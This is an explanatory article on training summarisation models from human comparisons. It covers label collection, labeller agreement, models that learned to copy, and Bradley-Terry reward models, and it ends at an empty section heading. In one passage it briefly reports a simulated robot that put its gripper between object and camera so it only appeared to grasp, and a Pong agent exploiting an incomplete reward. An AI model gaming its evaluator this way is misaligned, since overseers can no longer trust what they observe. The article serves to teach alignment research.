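# Learning human preferences from feedback on summaries

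## Why a good summary is hard to define, and the idea of learning from comparisons

Learning from feedback on summaries is a way to train a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another, when nobody can write a rule for what it should produce. People read two or more summaries of the same text and pick the best. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. Researchers have worked on this method since 2019, several of them because they were interested in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Summaries suited that interest because most readers can tell a good one from a bad one, but nobody has a formula for the difference.

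### Two summaries of one post

On the discussion site Reddit, a 20-year-old man asks what to bring on a date at the beach the next day, and what to do there. It is his first actual date, even though he had a girlfriend for three years. He met his date at a festival a few days ago, where they talked, danced a bit and held hands. They are going to cycle half an hour to the beach, and the weather is not good enough for swimming. He is nervous and excited.

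*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shows this post with several summaries. The man's own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified", and then he asks what to bring and do. A summary from one of the paper's models begins "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", followed by a request for tips on the same two points and a mention that the writer is a bit nervous and excited.

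The man's version is shorter, at 21 words against 28, and it mentions the three-year relationship. But it is misleading, since most readers would think he is dating again after a break-up. The model's version is accurate but includes an unnecessary "Thanks!" Both leave out that the two have already spent time together, which might be useful to anyone giving advice, but adding it would make either summary longer. Whether the extra words are worth including depends on the reader. The topic is enough for someone deciding whether to open the post, but someone about to answer it needs to know the circumstances. OpenAI, where Stiennon and colleagues worked, made the same point when it announced the research: people weigh conciseness against coverage differently, and the right length depends on the purpose.

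A formula for summary quality would need fixed weights, so that one misleading phrase would count as much as some number of missing facts. Stiennon and colleagues instead gave their labellers, the people they paid to judge summaries, a list of six qualities in rough order of importance (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style) and warned them that there were no hard and fast rules for trading one off against another.

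Trained labellers can still disagree. In another post, a woman planning her wedding fears that she will cry over her absent mother while trying on dresses, and that this will offend her future mother-in-law. She also has trouble getting her bridal party together. One summary covers both the dresses and the bridal party, but wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but mentions only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second. Stiennon and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the conflict, so it doesn't show how often such splits occur.

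*Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) reports a more systematic test, in which people summarised 100 news articles and highlighted the sentences they relied on. The articles averaged about 17 sentences, and at least three of the five annotators agreed on only 0.6 sentences per article. When the researchers told annotators to answer three given questions in the summary, that figure rose to 1.4. A stated purpose therefore increased agreement, but most of the selection still depended on individual judgement.

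### Imitating human summaries

For a long time, researchers avoided the problem by treating a summary that a person had already written, called a reference summary, as the right answer. The web has many of these, and two collections of them matter most here.

The TL;DR dataset is named after the Reddit habit of ending a long post with a short summary marked "too long; didn't read". Webis (2017), a research group, gathered about four million pairs of posts and summaries posted from 2006 to 2016. Stiennon and colleagues cut these to 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. About two thirds of the remaining posts are about relationships. CNN/DM, the other dataset, pairs articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* with the bullet-point highlights that the articles' writers supplied.

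A model that learns by imitation reads the source text x and tries to predict the reference summary one token at a time. Training lowers this quantity:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reference, and p is the probability that the model gives to each. The sum uses only the probabilities of the reference's own words. Suppose the reference reads "the club dismissed its coach", and the model gives "dismissed" a probability of 0.6. The loss at that word is the same whether the remaining 0.4 goes to "fired", which would be fine, or to "promoted", which would be false. Stiennon and colleagues' first objection to imitation is that the training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym.

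They also object to the references themselves. The loss falls when the model gives more probability to the human summaries in the dataset, including the many poor ones. According to the TL;DR dataset's description on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, some Reddit users write a TL;DR to ask a question or pass judgement rather than to summarise. In CNN/DM, Kryściński and colleagues found leftover web code, placeholder text and links to other stories. One reference about the footballer Michael Carrick ends with an invitation to read an article on a Christmas party. They estimate that such noise affects only 0.47% of the training examples, but 5.92% of the validation examples and 4.19% of the test examples.

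Reference summaries that look clean can also be bad. Stiennon and colleagues compared the CNN/DM reference summaries with lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article. In 20 of 143 cases, their labellers rated lead-3 higher by at least three points on a seven-point scale. When the researchers read those 20 references, they found that 13 left out a key point, often because they were meant for someone who had seen the headline, which the dataset does not include. Ten contained information that was not in the article, and imitating references like these trains a model to make things up.

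The model is also used differently from how it is trained. During training it always continues text written by a human, but when it writes a summary it continues its own text, so an early mistake can leave it continuing text unlike anything in the training examples.

### Counting shared words

Researchers also needed a way to score their models' summaries, and they usually used ROUGE, a family of measures of how much of a summary's wording also occurs in the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. In the common version, the score is twice the number of shared words or pairs divided by the total number in the two texts, so identical texts score 1.

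Take an invented reference: "The court cleared the mayor of fraud." Here are two candidates.

| Candidate summary | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court convicted the mayor of fraud. | No | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Judges found the mayor not guilty of fraud. | Yes | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The false summary shares six of its seven words with the reference, for a ROUGE score of 12/14, or 0.86. The true one shares four of its eight words, for a score of 8/15, or 0.53. ROUGE counts only exact matches, so "not guilty" gets no credit for meaning the same as "cleared", and "convicted" lowers the score no more than any other substitute would.

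Real systems make this kind of error. Kryściński and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand and found factual inconsistencies in 60 of them. One summary misidentified a teacher who had tackled a teenage gunman as the shooter. Most of the words in such a summary are right, so counting overlapping words is unlikely to catch the mistake.

The summaries in that check were abstractive, meaning that the system put the content in new words. An extractive system copies sentences or phrases from the source, which usually keeps statements true. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) warned in *Newsroom* that ROUGE alone is biased against abstractive systems because they paraphrase more. When people also rated the systems, none scored above a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source.

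That baseline is strong on news because journalists put the most important facts first. In one of Kryściński and colleagues' studies, annotators made nearly 60% of their selections from the first third of the article. On CNN/DM, lead-3 scored 40.2 out of 100 on ROUGE-1. Thirteen published models scored between 39.5 and 41.6, and five of them did worse than lead-3. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers also liked lead-3, giving it an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the reference summaries 5.54. Lead-3 was about 50% longer, which explains much of the gap, but it still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after a correction for length. Even a model that imitated the references perfectly would therefore have been rated below lead-3. Mainly for this reason, Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit posts, where their labellers rated simple copying poorly.

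ROUGE is still useful for ranking whole systems, which it does fairly well when its scores are averaged over many documents. But many groups had begun to use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a program tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to get a higher score. This use is harder because ROUGE has to distinguish good summaries from mediocre ones of the same article. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) found in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* that it could hardly do so.

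### Learning the goal from comparisons

The solution came from work on simulated robots and video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) considers goals such as scrambling an egg, for which nobody knows how to write a suitable reward. Demonstrating the behaviour can be just as hard, for example when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a person's. But people can often recognise what they want when they see it. So the researchers showed a person two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The person could also call it a tie or decline to compare. The researchers trained a neural network to produce rewards consistent with the answers, and used those rewards to train the simulated robot or game player.

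Asking people to compare two clips or summaries lets them weigh merits against faults without having to say how much each one counts. Christiano and colleagues also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

The design uses a network to predict reward because human time is scarce. A program may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch, so it learned mostly from the predicted reward. Human judgements covered less than 1% of its interactions. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes this design as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour.

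On eight standard robotics simulations, training on 700 comparisons per task worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and with human feedback the program never got past the first level of Qbert. The best-known result is a backflip by a one-legged simulated robot, which took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the resulting backflip as a lot less elegant.

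Two failures from the same project are relevant to later work. When people gave feedback only at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to keep the ball going back and forth forever, because the learned reward had captured only part of the goal. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the evaluator to be grasping it.

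In 2019 two groups applied the idea to summaries. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, collected 60,000 human choices for each of TL;DR and CNN/DM. The resulting models mostly copied whole sentences. Böhm and colleagues, based mainly in Darmstadt, trained a reward model on existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries of CNN/DM articles. The model took only the article and the summary as input, so they no longer needed reference summaries once they had trained it.

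Stiennon and colleagues built on both, and their version has become the standard description of the method. They began with a supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries, and then followed three steps. First, they collected summaries of Reddit posts from several sources, including the current model and the people who wrote the posts, and asked labellers to choose the better summary in each pair. Second, they trained a reward model on these choices to score any summary of a post, with higher scores for summaries that labellers would be more likely to prefer. Third, they used reinforcement learning to train the policy, their term for the model that writes the summaries, to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the supervised baseline. They could then send the new policy's summaries to labellers and repeat the steps.

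Researchers whose larger concern was AI safety had several reasons to study summaries. Ziegler and colleagues argued that people express complicated values mostly in language, so a method that had worked in simulators needed to be tested on text. Stiennon and colleagues wanted a task subjective enough that human judgement seemed hard to replace. They also wanted mistakes to do little harm and be easy to spot. A Reddit post in their dataset has at most 512 tokens, so anyone who doubts a summary can check it against the post in a few minutes. They expected more capable systems to make subtler and more serious errors, and they hoped to apply the method next to tasks whose results people cannot easily evaluate.

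## How comparisons of summaries are collected, and what labellers reward

A reward model learns only from labellers' choices, so if they favour something other than quality in a summary, training will favour it too. OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 projects are useful to compare because they used similar methods on posts from the same Reddit dataset but collected their labels very differently. The models trained on the 2019 labels did little except copy their source text.

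### The labelling task

Ziegler and colleagues bought their labels from Scale AI, a company that hires freelancers to label data. The researchers' software sent Scale a text with four summaries, and Scale returned the number of the summary that a labeller thought best. Reading the text takes time, so offering four summaries instead of two gave more information per reading.

The short instructions described a good summary of a Reddit post as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one as one that included information not in the post. For news articles, the researchers added that quotations had to appear word for word in the article. They also gave Scale about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves.

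Scale checked the work with test questions. A few trusted labellers judged a large set of summaries, and Scale kept the cases on which several of them agreed. It mixed these cases into the real work and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. All the test summaries came from the model as it was before training, so they became easier to spot as training changed the model's style.

### Choices or scores

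An earlier version of the task asked labellers to score each summary from 1 to 10. A score can give more information than a comparison, but Ziegler and colleagues dropped scores for three reasons. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, so one person's 6 might be another's 8. Scores also drifted during training, because labellers got used to the changing policy's output. And when most scores were 7s and 8s, a labeller could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy and little reading. In tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores.

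When labellers choose between two summaries, differences in their personal rating scales don't matter. One labeller might score the summaries 4 and 6 and another might score them 7 and 8, but both would choose the second.

Some evidence favours scoring outputs one at a time over choosing between pairs. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), students judged 800 machine translations from German. Sixteen students scored single translations out of five, and 14 chose between pairs. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for agreement no better than chance), was 0.23 for scores and 0.24 for choices. Correcting the scores for each student's average and spread raised agreement to 0.28. A reward model trained on the corrected scores also tracked translation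 quality better than one trained on choices.

That correction accounts for differences in how people use a scale, but it assumes that each person uses it consistently over time, which Ziegler and colleagues' labellers did not. Results also vary with the task. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators agreed more when they compared pairs than when they gave scores. Each annotator's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65 out of 5, and one annotator gave the lowest or highest possible score 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time.

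Most developers now use comparisons. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they often ask how strongly a labeller prefers one answer, but usually keep only which answer was preferred when training the reward model. Developers still use scores alongside comparisons in evaluation. For *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, annotators scored each of two answers from 1 to 5, then said which was better and whether it was slightly or much better. The finer preference scale did not change how the models ranked, but it made annotators more confident in their judgements.

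### Online and batched collection

The policy's summaries change as it trains. A reward model that has seen only early summaries must then score text unlike anything it learned from. Ziegler and colleagues therefore collected labels online, which means that labellers judged the current policy's summaries while training was still running. Each run had two million episodes, in each of which the policy wrote one summary and received a reward. Before episode n could begin, the researchers required this many labels:

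l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × [1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²]

Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before the run and N is the final total. The formula schedules most labels early in the run. Halfway through, n/2,000,000 is 0.5 and the bracket equals 0.75, so three quarters of the N − N₀ labels due during the run must have arrived. If labelling fell behind this schedule, the run paused. The researchers trained the reward model before the first episode and retrained it 19 times during the run.

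They compared online collection with offline collection, in which labellers saw only summaries from the model as it was before training. With 60,000 labels each, the online model beat the offline model in 64% of comparisons on TL;DR and 65% on CNN/DM. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for TL;DR, but its table of results gives 64%.) These figures are noisy. In the same table, the model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 in only 40% of comparisons on TL;DR. For simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful style, 5,000 labels were enough and offline collection worked equally well.

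Online collection was hard to run. Labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019). By the time Scale identified a poor labeller, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. A bug in one part could spoil the whole run, and a bug that reversed the reward went unnoticed until training had finished because the researchers were asleep. They concluded that poor data had limited their results and that the online set-up had made the data worse. They recommended working in batches instead: collect many labels, train the reward model, train the policy with the reward model fixed, and then collect the next batch of labels on the new policy's outputs.

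Stiennon and colleagues followed that advice in 2020. Their four successive sets of training data contained roughly 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons, each set including the one before. In the last set, nearly half the comparisons involved a reference summary, and fewer than a quarter involved a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers had no systematic plan for which models to sample, and chose what seemed best at the time. In most batches they repeated the comparison between the supervised baseline and the reference summary, to see whether labellers' standards were shifting. The results stayed about the same.

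Other companies also collected comparisons in repeated rounds. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that crowdworkers clearly preferred models trained with fresh rounds of comparisons over those trained on a fixed dataset. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Anthropic typically ran these rounds weekly.

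Fully online collection may still be more efficient if someone can solve its practical problems. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices, and selected answers to compare partly by how uncertain the reward model was about them. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched offline training on 200,000. But the choices came from a simulator, a larger reward model that Google had trained on human feedback. The simulator responds immediately and doesn't become careless as human labellers can, so the experiment could not test the quality control that the 2019 team had been unable to manage.

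### Models that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues tested each pair of their 2019 models on 1,024 posts or articles, with three labellers voting on each. Labellers preferred the summaries from the model trained on 60,000 labels to the reference summaries 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% of the time on CNN/DM. The researchers found these numbers worrying, and when they examined the summaries, they saw that the model was copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/DM. In the reference summaries, only about 1% and 3% of sentences were copies.

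Nothing in the model's design made it copy, and it was somewhat selective about what it copied. Its summaries began with the post's first three words for 28% of all Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of those that opened with a greeting or a filler word such as "hey" or "so". However, the model already tended to skip such openings before any human feedback, so the reward model may have learned only to reward copying. Labellers slightly preferred a cruder form of copying, lead-3, which takes the first three sentences of the text. It beat the trained model in 55% of comparisons on TL;DR and 60% on CNN/DM.

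Copying kept the summaries faithful to their sources. The researchers read each model's summaries of 30 texts from each dataset and counted how many made only claims that the source supported.

| Model | TL;DR: sentences copied | TL;DR: accurate summaries | CNN/DM: sentences copied | CNN/DM: accurate summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any summary training | 4% | 6 of 30 | 8% | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised baseline | 3% | 8 of 30 | 16% | 19 of 30 |
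| Supervised baseline, then human feedback | 6% | 11 of 30 | 30% | 20 of 30 |
| Human feedback only | 71% | 26 of 30 | 98% | 29 of 30 |

The models that paraphrased often swapped names or combined parts of different sentences into false statements. The model trained with both supervised learning and human feedback had the best ROUGE scores of the models, but labellers preferred the model that only copied text from the source over it 80% of the time on TL;DR and 74% on CNN/DM.

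Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. The original model sometimes copied, and its copied summaries were accurate, so training made copying more common. On this account, the fault lay in the instructions, which the labellers had followed.

This does not explain why labellers preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries, by 97% to 3% on TL;DR and 89% to 11% on CNN/DM. The OpenAI researchers read the references and found them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Their other explanation is that labellers wanted to work quickly and may have followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it", because copied sentences are quick to check for.

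The agreement figures fit the second explanation. When choosing among four TL;DR summaries, two labellers agreed 46% of the time, an author and a labeller 38%, and two authors 61%. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. Labellers would agree with each other more than with the authors if they shared a rule that the authors did not use. The margins of error are wide, so this evidence is only suggestive. These figures come from the paper's table, but its text gives 46% as the agreement between authors and labellers.

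### Training the labellers

In 2020 the researchers worked directly with about 80 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, they paid by the hour, regardless of how many summaries a person judged, which removed one reason to rush. Of the 21 labellers who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and most had a degree.

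New labellers began with paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons they saw at once which summary the researchers had chosen, and why. The researchers kept the people who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, a comparison went as follows:

1. The labeller read the summaries without seeing the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. Stiennon and colleagues call these notes "naive interpretations".
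2. The labeller then compared the summaries against the post.
3. The labeller marked a nine-point scale that ran from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other.

The notes reveal ambiguities that a reader who already knows the post would miss. For example, a labeller who had read only the man's own summary of his beach date would probably note down a break-up, then see the mistake on reading the post. Labellers also have to understand each summary to write the notes, which they would not have to do to search for copied sentences.

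Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show labellers where they differed from others. Labellers discussed hard cases in a chat room. The researchers also held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest labellers.

On pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised baseline, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures look far better than those of 2019, but agreeing on one of two summaries is easier than agreeing on one of four. A rough correction is to subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

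corrected agreement = (agreement − chance) / (100% − chance)

Chance is 25% for four summaries and 50% for two.

| Who is compared | 2019, TL;DR, four summaries | Corrected | 2020, TL;DR, two summaries | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 48% | 73% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 38% | 17% | 77% | 54% |
| Two labellers | 46% | 28% | 72% | 44% |

The comparison is inexact because the summaries came from different models, the 2020 figures leave out cases where someone had no preference, and the 72% covers the whole training set. Still, the researchers agreed with each other about equally in both projects, so the task had probably not become much easier. The big change was in how far labellers shared the researchers' standard. Agreement rates cannot show whether that standard was the right one.

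Agreement also depended on the comparison, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison. Two labellers agreed about 70% of the time on pairs from the supervised baselines, but only about 60% of the time on pairs from the best human-feedback policy. The margin of error is six points, but if the drop is real, labels become less reliable as a model improves, because the remaining differences between its summaries are harder to judge.

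One remedy is to have more people judge each pair. On pairs that enough labellers had judged, the majority choice of three labellers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. But this takes three times the work, and Stiennon and colleagues usually preferred to collect new comparisons instead.

The researchers also tried throwing out doubtful labels. For each labeller, they estimated how confident that person had to be for their labels to agree with the researchers' 80% of the time. Labels below that threshold improved the reward model less than the others did, but leaving them out made it less accurate. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either. A label that is right only somewhat more often than chance still carries some information, and with 65,000 comparisons the errors partly cancel out.

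The 2020 labellers no longer seem to have followed the copying rule. Stiennon and colleagues measured how much of each summary's wording came from the post. On pairs from the smaller supervised baseline, labellers chose the summary with more copying 58% of the time, and researchers chose it 62% of the time. Someone who ignored copying would choose it about half the time. The larger policy trained on the labellers' feedback copied slightly less than the supervised baseline of the same size.

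Labellers slightly preferred longer summaries. When both summaries came from the same model, they chose the longer one between 54% and 57% of the time. This preference had a large effect on the policies trained on these labels, which came to write summaries of nearly the maximum length allowed. To estimate how much length contributed to the policies' gains, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted labellers' choices from which policies had written the summaries and the ratio of their lengths. When they set the lengths equal, the larger policy's win rate against the reference summaries fell from about 70% to 65%, so length accounted for only a minority of its gains.

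### A comparison that split labellers four to three

The post about wedding dresses shows why careful labellers still disagree. Summary A covers both the dresses and the bridal party, while summary B is accurate but narrower.

Someone who had not read the post would think from A that a bride was reluctant to go dress shopping and had a disorganised bridal party. From B, they would learn that a woman expects to cry in front of her mother-in-law, but not that there was a wedding. Someone who had read it would see that A misstates the woman's worry and omits her absent mother, and that B gets the fear right but omits nearly everything that explains it.

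The researchers' guidelines put essence and clarity above accuracy, which favours A. Their rubric for rating single summaries is less helpful, because it has no rule for combining scores for accuracy and coverage. A summary that makes any claim the post does not support can score at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy, and one that lacks an important piece of information scores about 4 for coverage. A loses points on both, while B is fully accurate but loses more for coverage.

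If the researchers had asked only one of the seven labellers, as they did for most comparisons, A would have had a 4/7 (57%) chance of winning. If they had chosen three of the seven at random, there would have been 35 possible panels, and A would have had a majority in 22 of them (63%). Extra votes help correct mistakes, but most of this split comes from disagreement about what matters in a summary. The reward model would have received only the winner, not how close the vote was.

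Ziegler and colleagues had already suggested getting around this by asking labellers to describe what was wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two people who disagree about whether A's error is worse than B's omissions could probably still agree that both faults exist.

### Were labellers wrong to prefer lead-3?

On news articles, labellers in both projects preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries. In 2019 the researchers took this as a sign of careless work, but in 2020 they checked and mostly agreed with the labellers. In 20 of 143 cases, labellers had rated lead-3 far above a faulty reference, and their written explanations made sense. They had preferred the reference by as wide a margin in only 7 cases. The researchers had even told labellers to be lenient about choppy sentences, because the references began as bullet points.

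Excluding those 20 cases would narrow the 0.7-point gap between lead-3 and the references by about half a point. A minority of very bad references, together with lead-3's greater length, therefore explains most of the preference for lead-3. The 89% figure from 2019 is harder to explain this way, although the two projects used different questions and different labellers.

The case against the 2019 labellers is stronger on Reddit posts. They preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries 97% of the time, whereas the trained labellers of 2020 rated simple copying poorly on these posts. Part of the change may come from the references, because by 2020 the researchers had removed the shortest ones, which were usually bad. But posts often take several sentences to get to the point, so their openings are seldom good summaries. It is more likely that the 2019 labellers were taking a shortcut.

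Later work by another group supports the labellers' judgements of news summaries. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rate summaries from 18 model set-ups, and most scored above the CNN/DM references. The researchers then paid freelance writers $4 an article for new summaries. Across CNN/DM and a similar BBC dataset, these scored 4.39 out of 5 for coherence, against 3.59 for the old references, so people evidently did reward human summaries when they were good.

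Zhang and colleagues also asked six annotators to compare the freelancers' summaries with those of an OpenAI model that copied much longer stretches of the article. Neither was preferred overall, but the annotators hardly agreed with each other, with an alpha of 0.07. One annotator had also written summaries for the project, mostly in their own words, yet preferred the copying model's summaries 57% of the time. A labeller can therefore sincerely prefer copied text, and a comparison alone does not show whether they liked the article's wording or were only saving time.

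## The reward model: predicting which summary people prefer

Each comparison records only which of two summaries a labeller preferred, but training a policy requires a score for every summary it writes. The reward model must therefore learn from these comparisons how to score any summary of a given post.

### A language model with one output

A language model normally ends in a layer that outputs a number for every token in its vocabulary, and these numbers become the probabilities of the next token. To make a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues started from their supervised baseline and added a final layer with a single output. In their larger reward model, which has 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), this output is a weighted sum of the 4,096 values the network uses to represent the input text.

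The supervised baseline already handles English and has seen many posts with their summaries, so it only has to learn what people prefer from the comparisons. The weights of the new layer start at random. These starting weights and the order of the training data affected the result, so the researchers trained between three and ten versions of each reward model and kept the one that did best on comparisons held back from training. For this selection they used only labels given with high confidence.

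### From choices to a loss

Training needs a formula that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that each item has a strength, and that an item's chance of winning is its strength divided by the combined strength of the pair. If summaries A and B have scores r_A and r_B, their strengths are e^(r_A) and e^(r_B), so:

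P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) leaves an expression that depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into something to minimise. For a post x, each comparison then contributes:

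loss = −log σ(r(x, y preferred) − r(x, y rejected))

Suppose the model scores the summary that the labeller preferred 0.5 higher than the other. It has then given that choice a probability of 62%, and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. The table shows other cases. Its last column is 1 minus the predicted probability, which is how strongly training pushes to widen the gap.

| Score of preferred summary minus score of rejected one | Predicted chance of the labeller's choice | Loss | Push to widen the gap |
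|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 38% | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

A confident mistake therefore changes the model far more than a confident correct prediction does.

The formula also allows for disagreement. If all seven votes on the wedding-dress post were in the training data, the loss would be lowest when the model gave summary A a 4/7 chance of being preferred, which means a score gap of log(4/3), or about 0.29. With only one vote per pair, as in most of the real data, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap widens. The gap stays limited because the same network must also fit thousands of similar pairs, and labellers chose the other way on some of them.

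Giving each summary a single score requires a strong assumption about people. If they prefer A to B 62% of the time and B to C 62% of the time, the two score gaps of 0.5 add up, and the model must predict that they prefer A to C 73% of the time. Real choices may not fit that pattern. A labeller might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its coverage and C to A for its style, and single scores cannot represent that cycle.

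### What the scores mean

The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0. A positive score then means that a summary scored higher than the average reference summary.

The training objective does not make scores comparable across posts. Labellers only compared summaries of the same post, so adding 10 points to the score of every summary of one post would not change the loss. A score of 1 on a post about fleas may therefore not be equivalent to a score of 1 on a post about a break-up.

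The size of the gap between two summaries' scores matters, because doubling every score would change the predicted probabilities. Gaps are measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and a gap of 0.5 corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1 that the higher-scoring summary is preferred. Stiennon and colleagues used this scale to check how they had cleaned the dataset. The summaries they had removed, mostly for being too short or too long, scored on average more than 0.5 nats below those they kept.

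A reward model is well calibrated if, when it predicts a 62% chance that people will prefer a summary, they choose that summary 62% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests this on recent reward models, using questions with four candidate answers. The better calibrated models also tended to pick the right answer more often, but some did well on one measure and less well on the other.

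### Learning from 2,500 rated summaries

In 2019, Böhm and colleagues tested whether a model could learn human judgements of summaries from very little data. They used ratings that Chaganty and colleagues had collected for 500 CNN/DM articles. Each article had four summaries from automatic systems and one reference summary, for a total of 2,500. Five crowdworkers rated each summary on a three-point scale from −1 to 1, and the researchers averaged the five ratings of overall quality.

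They compared two ways of learning from these averages. In the first, they trained the model to predict the rating itself. In the second, they turned the five summaries of each article into ten pairs and trained the model with the Bradley-Terry loss to predict which summary in each pair had the higher rating. They represented the texts with BERT, a Google language model already trained on a large body of text. Because they had so little data, they left BERT unchanged and trained only a small network on top of it.

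They then measured how well each method's ranking of summaries matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. They also counted how many of the summaries each method picked as good were good by human ratings, meaning people rated them at least 0.5 on average and among the best two of the five.

| Method | Needs a reference summary? | Correlation with human ratings | Picks that were really good |
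|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Yes | 0.29 | 39% |
| ROUGE-2 | Yes | 0.26 | 41% |
| Learned reward, predicting ratings | No | 0.49 | 54% |
| Learned reward, predicting choices | No | 0.51 | 56% |

More than half of the summaries that ROUGE picked as good were not. The learned reward did much better.

Most of this improvement came from BERT. With two weaker text representations, the same kind of network reached correlations of only 0.32 and 0.35 when trained on choices. Human ratings therefore help mainly when a model has already learned a lot about language, which also helps explain why the OpenAI researchers began from a trained summariser.

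Predicting choices worked slightly better than predicting ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues had found the reverse for translations, but the students in their study made the choices directly. Here the choices came from averages of five ratings, and averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings.

Böhm and colleagues then used the learned reward to train summarisers. In their cleanest test, they took an existing system that selects sentences from an article and then rephrases them, and trained the selecting part once with ROUGE as the reward and once with the learned reward. Three people rated the results on 20 articles. The learned reward raised the average rating from 1.75 to 2.20 out of 3. The summary from the system trained with it got the higher rating for 75% of the articles, and the summary from the ROUGE-trained system did for 15%. The learned reward also lowered the ROUGE-1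 score from 40.9 to 39.2, so a researcher relying on ROUGE would have chosen the system that people rated lower.

The rephrasing part had no training on human ratings, and it still made mistakes. One article reported that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, was almost two hours late for a workout. The summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

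In a second test, a system that only copied sentences scored 2.52 with the learned reward, and two earlier systems scored 2.27 and 1.66. This is weaker evidence for the reward because the systems also differed in design, and the researchers had given theirs a bonus for each of the article's first three sentences it selected.

### More comparisons and larger models

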